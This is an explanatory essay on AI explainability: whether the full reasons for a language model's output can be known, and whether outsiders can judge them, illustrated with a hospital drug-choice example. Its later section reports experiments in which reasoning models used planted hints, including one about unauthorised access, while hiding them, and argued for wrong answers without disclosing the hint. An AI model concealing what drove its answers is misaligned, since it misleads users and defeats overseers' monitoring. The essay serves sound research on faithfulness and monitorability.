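# Can the full reasons behind an AI system's outputs be known, and can outsiders judge them?

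## What counts as an AI system's reasons

Explainability research tries to explain why an AI system gave one answer and not another. Much of it now concerns language models, programs that generate text and that people consult for advice. Suppose a hospital uses one to help choose medicines. A doctor enters the record of a patient with an infection and asks whether to give drug A or drug B, and the system recommends drug B. When the doctor asks why, the system gives a short explanation: the patient's kidneys work poorly, so drug A, which the body clears through the kidneys, would build up to a harmful level, whereas the liver clears drug B.

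The doctor can doubt this explanation in two ways. She may suspect that the weak kidneys had little to do with the recommendation, or were only part of what led to it. Someone who knew no medicine could in principle settle that doubt, because it is about how the system reached its recommendation. Or she may accept that the weak kidneys led to the recommendation but be unable to tell whether they are a good reason to prefer B, because she has never prescribed either drug. Her ability to judge that depends on the medicine involved and how much of it she knows.

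### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on large amounts of data, and it learns its own ways of solving problems. No programmer wrote a rule about kidneys into the system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

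The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training sets the weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, partly based on human ratings. The weights don't change when the hospital asks its question.

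The software then produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It splits the doctor's text into tokens and turns each into a row of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are the same for every patient, to produce new numbers specific to this input, called activations. The last layer gives a probability for each token that might come next, written p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ; w), where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far and w stands for all the weights. The software picks one token, often by a random draw that favours the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

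The same loop generates the sentence about kidneys after the words "drug B" and partly based on them. The software keeps no log of reasons to copy into the explanation. The explanation may therefore match the computation that produced the recommendation, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does.

### Where its knowledge sits

Training encodes a language model's medical knowledge in its weights, not in a list of rules. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) calls this parametric knowledge, as opposed to knowledge that the system retrieves from outside at the time of use. Some older systems did store their medical knowledge much like a reference book. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used hand-coded rules and could list the ones that had contributed to a particular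 diagnosis.

The weights that support a fact also vary with the task, according to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026). The weights a model uses to answer a question about how the body clears drug A may therefore differ from those that supply the same fact when it recommends drug B. A model can also have a fact stored and still fail to answer a plain question about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests storage separately, by giving the model the original source text up to the word that completes the fact and checking whether the model fills it in.

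An account of the system's reasons has to include the context as well as the weights. The context is all the text that the model processes for this answer. In the hospital, that might include the patient's record, the hospital's standing instructions, a treatment guideline and the results of a database search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as web access and filters. The tool that advises the doctor is a system in this sense.

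Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that their weights can also hold conflicting versions of a fact. If the guideline recommends drug A and the training texts recommended drug B, the doctor cannot tell from the recommendation alone which one the model followed. Context usually helps. In the experiments of *KScope* (2025), supporting context raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model and dataset, though least on Hemonc, which covers cancer medicine. In a few cases it did harm. One small model, for example, guessed more often when given context for questions from the medical dataset PubMedQA.

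*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes one experimental exception, a model that learns during pre-training to leave facts in a separate index and fetch them when needed, which would bring it a little closer to MYCIN. For an ordinary model, "background knowledge" has to mean the contents of both the weights and the context. The doctor can read the guideline and the patient's record, but she cannot read what the weights hold about drug A.

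### Causes, justifications and good explanations

A "reason" can mean a cause, which produced the output, or a justification, which would support the output whether or not it played any part in producing it. Anthropic's researchers found an example of the difference when they traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which justifies the answer but did not produce it.

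The model might cite the patient's kidneys to explain why it recommended drug B, just as a model might cite carrying the 1 to explain how it got 95, even though something else produced the answer. For example, suppose the software pastes the hospital's list of approved drugs into the context, drug B comes first, and the model would have recommended whichever drug came first. Then the order of the list caused the recommendation, and the patient's kidneys are at most a justification for it.

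An explanation can accordingly be good in one respect and bad in another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's real reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. They complain that researchers often conflate the two. Neither word settles whether the reasons are any good, and for that it helps to have two more. An explanation is sound if its stated reasons are true and do support the output. It is judgeable, for a given reader, if that reader is able to assess its soundness. Each of these properties can be present while another is missing:

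| Explanation the doctor receives | How things stand | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug B came first on the hospital's list." | The order of the list did produce the recommendation. | Faithful | Plausible: no doctor would prescribe on that ground |
| "Drug A reacts badly with the patient's blood-pressure tablets." | There is no such reaction, but it resembles some that the doctor knows. | Plausible | Sound |
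| "The kidneys are weak, and drug A leaves the body through them." | This is true and favours drug B, but the order of the list produced the recommendation. | Sound | Faithful |
| "The patient weighs 40 kilograms, too little for drug A." | The record gives 80 kilograms. | Judgeable | Sound |
| "This combination of six blood values predicts that drug A will fail." | The prediction is correct and did produce the recommendation, but the doctor has no means of checking it. | Sound | Judgeable |

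The unfaithful kidney explanation does no harm to this patient, who gets the right drug and whose doctor hears a good reason for it. But the system will also recommend drug B for the next patient, whose kidneys are healthy and who would do better on drug A, and a doctor who believed the explanation will not expect that. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) give clinical decision support as a setting where unfaithful explanations can lead to wrong treatment if the doctor accepts them without checking. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They think the worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model.

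An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a separate quality. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust those answers more, and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

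Plausibility and judgeability depend on the reader, unlike faithfulness and soundness. A hospital pharmacist may be able to assess a claim about how the body clears drug A, while the patient can only take it on trust.

### Where explanations come from

A self-explanation is the system's own account in words of why it gave an output, like the note about the kidneys. It is the easiest kind to obtain, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that developers train language models in a way that favours plausible self-explanations over faithful ones.

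A chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem step by step before giving its final answer. The model generates the answer with that text in its context, so the chain of thought, unlike a statement written afterwards, can help produce the answer.

An internal account is an explanation that researchers build from a model's weights and activations, such as the account of how a model adds 36 and 59. Anthropic says its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words.

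Tracing an output to training data means looking for texts whose absence would have changed the model's answer, such as a group of case reports on drug A and kidney failure. Checking this directly would require retraining the model without those texts, so researchers usually estimate their effect.

The hospital has access to less than this. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software developers, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers receive at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also offers summaries instead of the raw text, according to its *Reasoning models*. A doctor who reads "the model's reasoning" on her screen may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's reasoning. There may also be less to summarise. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's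 statement that the set of tasks its model GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

### The two claims

The doctor's doubts about one recommendation generalise into two claims about AI systems.

- The completeness claim: nobody can know the full reasons behind an AI system's output, where the full reasons are everything that made a difference to it.
- The judgeability claim: a reader who lacks the system's background knowledge cannot assess even a faithful explanation of its output.

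Both claims are strong, since each says that something is impossible, not just difficult. If the completeness claim covered every AI system, MYCIN would be evidence against it, at least at the level of rules, because it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. The interesting version of the claim is about trained networks such as language models.

Either claim could be true without the other, because a reader might be unable to judge a complete explanation yet able to judge part of an incomplete one. Suppose the completeness claim is true and no one will ever list everything behind the recommendation of drug B. The doctor might still receive a faithful account of one part, that the kidney result made the difference. She can judge that reason by finding the result in the record and looking up how the body clears drug A. In a real example, when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's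 researchers found signs inside the network of the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. They had nothing like a complete account of the computation, yet anyone who remembers school arithmetic can judge that step.

Suppose instead that the completeness claim is false, and the hospital obtains a complete account of the recommendation based on six blood values, including every weight and activation and every training text that mattered. The doctor may still be unable to tell whether the pattern reflects the biology of the infection or an accident of the records the model learned it from. MYCIN raises the same difficulty on a small scale, since a patient could read every rule behind a diagnosis and still not know whether the rules were good medicine.

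In this second case, a doctor who had the complete account would still lack the system's background knowledge. The account would contain that knowledge, but it would be too long for any doctor to absorb. One could object that anyone who has the account also has the knowledge, but this is true only for a reader with unlimited time and understanding, and the judgeability claim is not about such a reader.

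*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a related distinction. It scores a chain of thought separately for legibility, which is whether a typical person can follow the text unaided, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. A chain of thought in a foreign language can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Even perfect legibility doesn't guarantee judgeability, because the doctor may follow every step from the six blood values to drug B and still not know whether the first step is true.

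## Whether a complete account of an output can exist

In the completeness claim, the full reasons behind an output are everything that made a difference to it. If the system recommended drug B, that could mean every event that led to the recommendation, back to the writing of the texts the model learned from. A philosopher might add the laws and mechanisms that connect those events. An engineer would more likely mean all the numbers the software computed for this patient, and the doctor may only want to know what made the system choose B rather than A. Whether a complete account exists depends on which of these a person means.

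### The causal history

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Without any one of these, the crash would not have happened or would have been much less likely. Each cause has its own causes, so the history also includes the driver's bad upbringing, the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. It also includes the steps between these causes and the crash, such as the swerve caused by the corner and the oncoming car, and the skid that the swerve helped to cause. Lewis leaves open only whether such histories are "infinite or merely enormous".

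He suggests calling the largest body of true information about an event's causal history its "whole explanation", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know it or pass it on. For the recommendation of drug B, it would include the kidney result, the doctor's wording, the random draw that picked each token, the training texts that mention drug A, and whatever led people to write those texts. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, estimates that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, learned from about 245 billion words, and that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish them. Developers may also withhold or destroy the training data. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

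If "the full reasons" means the whole causal history, the completeness claim is true. But it is then equally true of a car crash and of the doctor's own prescriptions, so it is not specific to AI.

Lewis still thinks people can explain a crash, even though its history is endless. If one person blames the bald tyre and another the driver's drunkenness, they may be picking out different parts of the same history, perhaps because one wants to know what could have been fixed and the other who was at fault. The information in an explanation can even be negative. If a CIA man was present when a statesman dropped dead, "just coincidence" is an explanation of sorts, because it rules out a plot. Similarly, "the order of the list played no part" would give the doctor information about the recommendation without naming a cause.

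Peter Railton's *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981) describes a related idea, the ideal explanatory text, an imaginary document that contains everything relevant to why an event happened, including the laws and structures through which its causes worked. For drug B, the text would have to explain why the network's arithmetic turns this patient's record into a high probability for that drug's name. Nobody writes such a text, but an ordinary explanation gives some of the information it would contain.

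According to Lloyd and Anderson's *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to theories that analyse scientific explanation wholly in pragmatic terms, because they leave no room for objective facts about what is relevant to what. He suggested that Railton's ideal text could supply those facts. In the hospital example, the doctor's interests determine which part of the text she wants to hear, but how the system works determines whether the order of the list belongs in the text.

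### The record of weights and activations

A complete record can exist for the last stage of the history. A developer that stores the model's weights, the context, the software and the random draws can run the computation again and record every activation. This record would cover everything that happened inside the network between the doctor's question and the words "drug B". It would not extend back to the training texts, because the weights do not show which text had which effect. Anyone can make such a record for a model whose weights are public. If a hospital uses a closed model, the developer can make the record but the hospital cannot.

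Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate how long a person would take to read a model's weights alone. A model with 7 billion weights, at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits. A person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take about 14 years. Suzuki and Wang regard a model of this size as extremely small by 2026 standards.

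Even a reader who spent 14 years going through the list of numbers would not learn whether the kidneys mattered, because nothing in it marks which numbers relate to kidneys. By contrast, each rule in the old rule-based program MYCIN was a statement about medicine. Sarkar concludes that weights and activations are not sufficient for an explanation until someone summarises them and puts them in context. He adds that they may not be necessary either. Physicists model fluid flow with equations that ignore individual particles, and a description of every particle could be the wrong level of detail for a question about flow.

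If knowing the full reasons means having a complete record of the computation, the developer knows them, and the claim that they can't be known is false. If it means understanding that record, the claim is much more plausible. The record is still useful to people who don't understand it, because it lets the developer change one thing in the input and run the system again. Researchers can also use it to build accounts of the model's internal workings, though several accounts may fit the same model.

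### Why drug B rather than drug A

The doctor probably wants none of this. Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Sarkar summarises a review by Miller of research on human explanation, which found that people mostly ask contrastive questions. They answer by selecting a few causes from a sometimes infinite number. Sarkar gives the example of a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I am hungry" may be true, but she wants to know why he didn't leave his brother's share alone.

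Suppose the patient's kidney filtration rate is 30, well below normal. The developer reruns the system with every whole number from 1 to 120 in place of the 30 and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The system recommends B for every rate below 40 and A for every rate from 40 upwards. The developer can then tell the doctor that the system recommended B rather than A because the rate was below 40. This is a complete answer to how the recommendation depended on the kidney result, given everything else about this patient, and adding the system's billions of weights would not change it.

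The answer is complete only for that question. If the doctor suspects that the order of the hospital's drug list also mattered, the developer has to vary the order too, and then vary the order and the kidney result together, because the kidney result might matter only when drug B comes first. Ten such factors with two settings each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to run, and thirty give more than a billion.

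The answer may not be short, either. A recommendation that rests on six blood values might switch between A and B in a pattern too irregular to describe in a sentence. If the software picks tokens at random, the system may recommend B for this patient in 93 runs out of 100, and the question then has to be about what raises or lowers that share. Still, some contrastive questions have answers that are both complete and short.

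### Sarkar's compression argument

Sarkar gives a reason to think that a usable explanation of an output can't be complete. A complete one would have to list all the model's parameters and activations, and perhaps more. A usable explanation is therefore a lossy compression, meaning that it leaves out information that can't be recovered from it. People can absorb only so much, and studies have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms users and undermines the explanation. Because models keep growing and this limit doesn't, Sarkar concludes that explanations of larger models must lose more detail and become less faithful to the predictions they explain.

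Sarkar is right that a short explanation loses part of the record, but it can still answer the question completely. The statement about filtration rates omits nearly all of the record but includes everything relevant to the doctor's question. His example of fluids supports this, since the flow equations leave out the particles and can still be used to answer questions about the flow. A model's size is also a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Sarkar mentions, a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

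Sarkar's argument also leaves open whether an explanation could be short without losing anything. Some compression is lossless, as when a program shrinks a file and later restores it exactly. Perhaps a page of rules that nobody has found yet could replace the billions of weights and reproduce everything the model does. Ruling this out would require a lower limit on the length of any description that preserves the model's behaviour, and Suzuki and Wang set out to prove such a limit.

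### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang argue that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of the following conditions.

- The system works in a complex environment, where no short program would produce the right outputs.
- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Under a strict definition, an explanation of a system's behaviour on one input is completely faithful if an interpretation program, fixed in advance, can compute from it the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. An arbitrary label that identifies the system doesn't qualify, because nobody could compute those probabilities from the label. By this definition, a model's source code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it.

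The theorem uses the logarithm of perplexity to measure performance. Perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the system gives to an output. If the system gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, the logarithm is 1 bit, and if the probability is 1/1,024, the logarithm is 10 bits. A good system has a low average logarithm because it gives high probabilities to the right outputs.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because printing them takes a program about as long as the list of digits itself. The theorem uses the conditional version, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the input.

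Interpretability is harder to define, and Suzuki and Wang do not try. They assume that a person can interpret an explanation only if it is reasonably short. If the other three conditions rule out a short explanation, they also rule out an interpretable one.

Write x for the input, y for an output, Q(y|x) for the probability that the system gives to y, and C(y|x) for the conditional complexity of y. The explanation is |e| characters long, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes, so that L|e| is roughly its length in bits. The theorem is then

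−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that is the same for every system, input and output.

The proof turns the explanation into a program for printing y. The interpretation program uses e to compute the probability of each possible output. A standard coding method then assigns shorter code words to likelier outputs, and the code word for y is about −log Q(y|x) bits long. A fixed decoding program can recover y from e and this code word. Combined, these pieces form a program that prints y, and the shortest program that prints y can't be longer, which gives the inequality. The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) covers the bits that mark where the explanation stops and the code word begins, and c covers the fixed programs.

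In a complex environment, C(y|x) is large on average, so at least one of the terms on the left must also be large, which means that the system performs badly or its explanation is long.

Suzuki and Wang show that the performance term does not always make up the whole difference, so the explanation sometimes has to be long. In an environment with one question, whose only right answer is a long and irregular string, a system that always gives this answer has a perfect score. The performance term is then zero, and the explanation must contain the string in some form. If the right outputs are instead fresh coin tosses, no system can predict them, so the performance term is large, and the explanation may be as short as "each side has probability one half".

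### One answer and a million answers

Suzuki and Wang state their result for AI systems in general, but how much it requires depends on how much output the explanation must cover. They do not work through the cases that follow, but the arithmetic requires only their inequality and a few standard facts.

The bound is weak for a single output. A program can always print y by quoting it, so C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. A recommendation of 2,000 characters at 7 bits each has a complexity of at most about 14,000 bits, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the recommendation itself. If the output is only "A" or "B", or a yes-or-no verdict, its complexity is too small to exceed the constant c, and the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. Averaging over many patients doesn't change this as long as each patient's recommendation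 has its own explanation.

Suzuki and Wang remark that an explanation of the system's whole behaviour must be at least as long as the explanation for any one input, give or take a constant. Treating many questions as a single input gives a much stronger result. For example, a million questions about medicines might each have 1,024 equally likely answers, so that each right answer carries 10 bits. If the answers are independent facts that no rule generates and that don't help predict one another, the list of right answers has a complexity of about 10 million bits.

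Suppose now that the system gives each right answer a probability of 99 per cent. The performance term is then about 0.0145 bits per question, or 14,500 bits for the million questions. The logarithmic term adds fewer than 50 bits. If the fixed programs are small by comparison, the explanation must contain the remaining 9.98 million bits or so. If the system guessed blindly, the performance term would be 10 bits per question, and the explanation could be almost empty.

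Anyone with a complete description of the good system's behaviour could use it to answer the million questions, so the description must contain the answers in some form. A complete account of everything the system does therefore contains its stored knowledge.

| What there is to read | Bits | Time to read it without a break |
|---|---|---|
| The 70,000 digits of pi that make up the record for memorising it | 233 thousand | Half an hour |
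| A million independent answers of 10 bits each | 10 million | 22 hours |
| The weights of a model with 1 billion of them, at 16 bits each | 16 billion | 4 years |
| The weights of a model with 7 billion of them, at 8 bits each | 56 billion | 14 years |

The counts for pi and the two models come from Suzuki and Wang, and the times are based on their figure for reading speed, 238 words a minute. Ten million bits is about 300,000 words, the size of a thick reference book. The doctor couldn't read that before prescribing, but it is much shorter than a list of weights. The shortest complete account of a real model can't be longer than its code and weights, because they already are one. It may be much shorter, but nobody can compute by how much, since there is no general method for finding the Kolmogorov complexity of a text.

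The bound also depends on the answers being independent facts. The answers to a million multiplications of five-digit numbers make a long list, but a short program produces them all, so an account of a perfect calculator could be brief. Medicine is somewhere in between, because a doctor can calculate doses but has to remember side effects. An explanation also doesn't have to repeat the hospital's treatment guideline if the hospital pastes it into every question, because the guideline is then part of x.

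Similarly, if the interpretation program already included a pharmacology textbook, the explanation could leave the textbook out, and the constant c would be correspondingly lower. The minimum length of a complete account therefore depends partly on what its reader already has.

### Reproducing behaviour and giving reasons

The obvious objection is that the theorem is about reproducing what a system does, whereas the doctor asked why it did it. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token, so it is certain to answer B for this patient. Then "the system answers B" is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on this input by Suzuki and Wang's definition, because the right interpretation program can compute every probability from it, but it gives no reason for the answer. Conversely, "B rather than A because the filtration rate was below 40" gives a reason and may be true,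 but nobody could reconstruct the system's other outputs from it.

Suzuki and Wang give a partial reply, pointing out that the theorem also applies if the network's internal states are counted as part of the output. The output then includes every activation, and quoting it would take a very long text. A complete description of the internal computation behind one recommendation may therefore have to be long, even when the recommendation is a single letter. But such a description is again a record of the computation, and the doctor would still have to find the reasons in it.

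Another objection concerns Suzuki and Wang's claim that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains. They consider that a long text might be easy to follow if it is regular, like a million repetitions of "01", but answer that a regular text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem would have ruled out. They don't discuss long texts that people consult without reading them through. A drug reference book is long and irregular, but a doctor can use its index to find what she needs. If a complete account of a system had a good index, nobody would have to absorb the whole account to use it.

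Suzuki and Wang name two limitations of their theorem. It covers only completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit on explanations that are nearly faithful or faithful about one part of the behaviour. It also ignores computing time, so a program counts as short even if it would take centuries to run. Elsewhere they concede that their argument rests on the hypothesis that the environment is complex in their sense. If someone found a short program that wrote text as well as a large language model does, that hypothesis would be false and the problem would disappear. They doubt that this will happen, because programs generated text poorly before large models.

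They conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness, because nobody can simplify the environment and few would accept poor performance or unreadable explanations. They say explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and governments should regulate on the assumption that the faithfulness of AI explanations is "always incomplete". They make one exception for users who can accept a simpler substitute that performs less well. For example, a hospital that replaced its language model with a few dozen rules could have a complete and readable account of those rules.

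The recommendation to explain only what matters is sensible, but Suzuki and Wang state the premise more strongly in one place, where they write that explanations will continue to be unfaithful. The theorem doesn't support that if "unfaithful" means misreporting what produced an output. An explanation can be accurate about the one thing it mentions while leaving out most of what a system does. The theorem therefore strongly supports the completeness claim when applied to everything a capable system does, but offers little support for it when applied to the reasons for one recommendation.

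### Scores for single features

Incomplete explanations can go wrong in other ways. Feature attribution, a common kind, scores each input feature by its contribution to the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods with two properties they call completeness and linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, have both.

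Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the system's output for this patient and its average output for a set of reference cases. It does not mean that the scores give the full reasons for the output. Linearity means that if the model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score that it would get alone.

Such a score can mislead. Suppose two models take only the filtration rate as input, the patient's rate is 30, and the two reference patients have rates of 10 and 90. The first model gives drug B a probability of 0.6 whatever the rate. The second gives it 0.9 at a rate of 10, 0.6 at 30 and 0.3 at 90, with a steady fall in between. Both models give this patient 0.6 and average 0.6 over the reference patients, so the score for the kidneys is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 in both, even though the second model's output depends entirely on the kidneys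 and the first model's doesn't depend on them at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen in ordinary neural networks and any other model class rich enough to include such bent lines. For any score and any behaviour near the patient's value, some model in such a class has both. Inferring from the score alone whether the model responds to a feature is therefore not guaranteed to be more accurate than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that such scores do not in general justify this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

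Theorems about the worst case often matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether one could tell from the scores if the model was sensitive to a feature at all, and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

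*Sum-of-Parts*, a 2023 paper on networks that attribute their own predictions, presents a related negative result, arguing that standard scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also presents a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. If kidney function and age matter only in combination, for example, one score for the pair may be accurate where two separate scores are not.

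The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, or methods that lack one of the two properties. One such method is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at the patient's exact values. It reliably shows whether the model responds to extremely small changes in a feature, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail. Self-explanations and internal accounts of a network also fall outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve", and recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, as the developer did with the filtration rates. In one of their examples, the model has ten features and its output can't change faster than its inputs do. About 20,000 runs are enough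 to detect, more than 90 per cent of the time and with no false alarms, that a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a doctor who asks about a few items in the record better than one who asks about all of them.

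## What makes an explanation faithful, and how that is tested

The developer could vouch for its statement about the filtration rate because it had rerun the model, but the doctor usually gets a self-explanation that nobody has checked this way. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's real reasoning process, but their definition doesn't include a way to test whether an explanation meets it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have no practical way to observe the true explanation of an answer and compare the stated one with it, so they have to look for indirect signs.

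### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Suppose the recommendation depended mostly on the kidney result, somewhat on the patient's age, slightly on the order of the hospital's drug list, and not at all on the patient's weight. An explanation that names the kidneys and age is closer to the truth than one that names only the kidneys, and both are much closer than one that names only weight. An explanation could also name all the right factors but get their relative importance wrong, or describe the model's behaviour correctly for most patients like this one but not for a few. A strict yes-or-no standard would call all of these explanations unfaithful. Sun describes explanations as inherently simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of how a model works, with the aim of matching its computation as closely as possible.

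An explanation can be flawed because it leaves out an influence or reports one that didn't exist. For example, "the kidneys are weak" is incomplete if age also affected the output, and "the patient weighs too little for drug A" is a false report if weight did not affect it. Researchers now disagree about whether an omission should count as unfaithfulness, largely because the best-known test checks only for omissions.

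### Planting an influence

Researchers can't list every influence on an answer, but they can add one and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model recommends drug A for a patient. The researchers add a line to the patient's record, "The head of pharmacy thinks drug B is right", and ask again. If the model now recommends drug B, the added line very probably made the difference, since nothing else in the input changed. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions that line.

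The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. Anthropic applied it to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were correct and some were deliberately wrong. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another placed it in what looked like metadata. A more worrying hint was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer and the choice of whether to use it.

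Averaged across hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39 per cent. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. In about four out of five of those cases, a reader of R1's reasoning would not have learned that it had used information it wasn't supposed to have.

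Anthropic found that chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, which suggests that the models were not leaving hints out to keep their answers short. Models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. The researchers then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its written reasoning would reveal more in it. The rate of mentions at first rose by a relative 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, but then levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively.

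In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for wrong answers that agreed with the hints. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a model must choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. This is worse than just leaving out the hint, because the argument presents fish as the answer the medical evidence supports.

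Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments were somewhat artificial. They used quiz questions, a limited range of hints and models from only two developers. The questions were also easy enough that the models didn't need to write out any reasoning, and on harder tasks a model might have to reveal what it relied on. We therefore can't assume the same rates in the hospital, where the doctor's question has no planted answer and the model may rely more on its written reasoning.

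A test with a planted hint is also limited to that hint. A model that mentions the head of pharmacy may still omit the influence of the drug list's order, which nobody thought to vary. It may also mention the note without having used it. And the test works only on models that follow hints, which Mayne and colleagues expect models to stop doing as they improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Their expectation may be too pessimistic about hint tests, since recent models still follow hints, though less readily when the hint is wrong.

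### Altering the stated reasoning

A chain of thought can help produce the answer, so researchers can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and in one version they replaced the whole chain with dots. If the model still recommends drug B when dots replace three paragraphs about kidneys, it didn't need those paragraphs to reach the recommendation.

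Tutek and colleagues (2025) alter the model's weights instead of the text. They train the model to forget one reasoning step, such as the claim that drug A leaves the body through the kidneys, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the model was using the information in that step, whether or not it needed to write it down.

Du and colleagues (2026) test which passages in a chain of thought matter without rewriting any of it. They cut the chain off at successive points, let the model continue many times from each point, and record how often it reaches the original answer. A passage mattered if adding it makes that answer clearly more or less likely. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the open model GPT-OSS-120B on a set of difficult science questions. About 42 per cent of the model's chains contained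 at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers detected no such passage in the other 58 per cent, although a reader might have thought every step was essential.

Those other chains may still have been accurate. Suppose the model's weights link a low filtration rate to drug B so strongly that it would recommend B without writing out any reasoning. A chain of thought that names the filtration rate would be accurate, but this test would count it as unfaithful because replacing it with dots would not change the recommendation. Tutek and colleagues' method might do better, because it tests whether the model relied on the fact at all.

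An unfaithful chain can also pass the test. If the order of the drug list leads the model to write about kidneys, and that text then leads it to recommend drug B, altering the text will change the recommendation. The test correctly shows that the text contributed, but it can't show what led the model to write it. The test also can't be used on an explanation written after the recommendation, because changing that explanation can't change an answer the model has already given.

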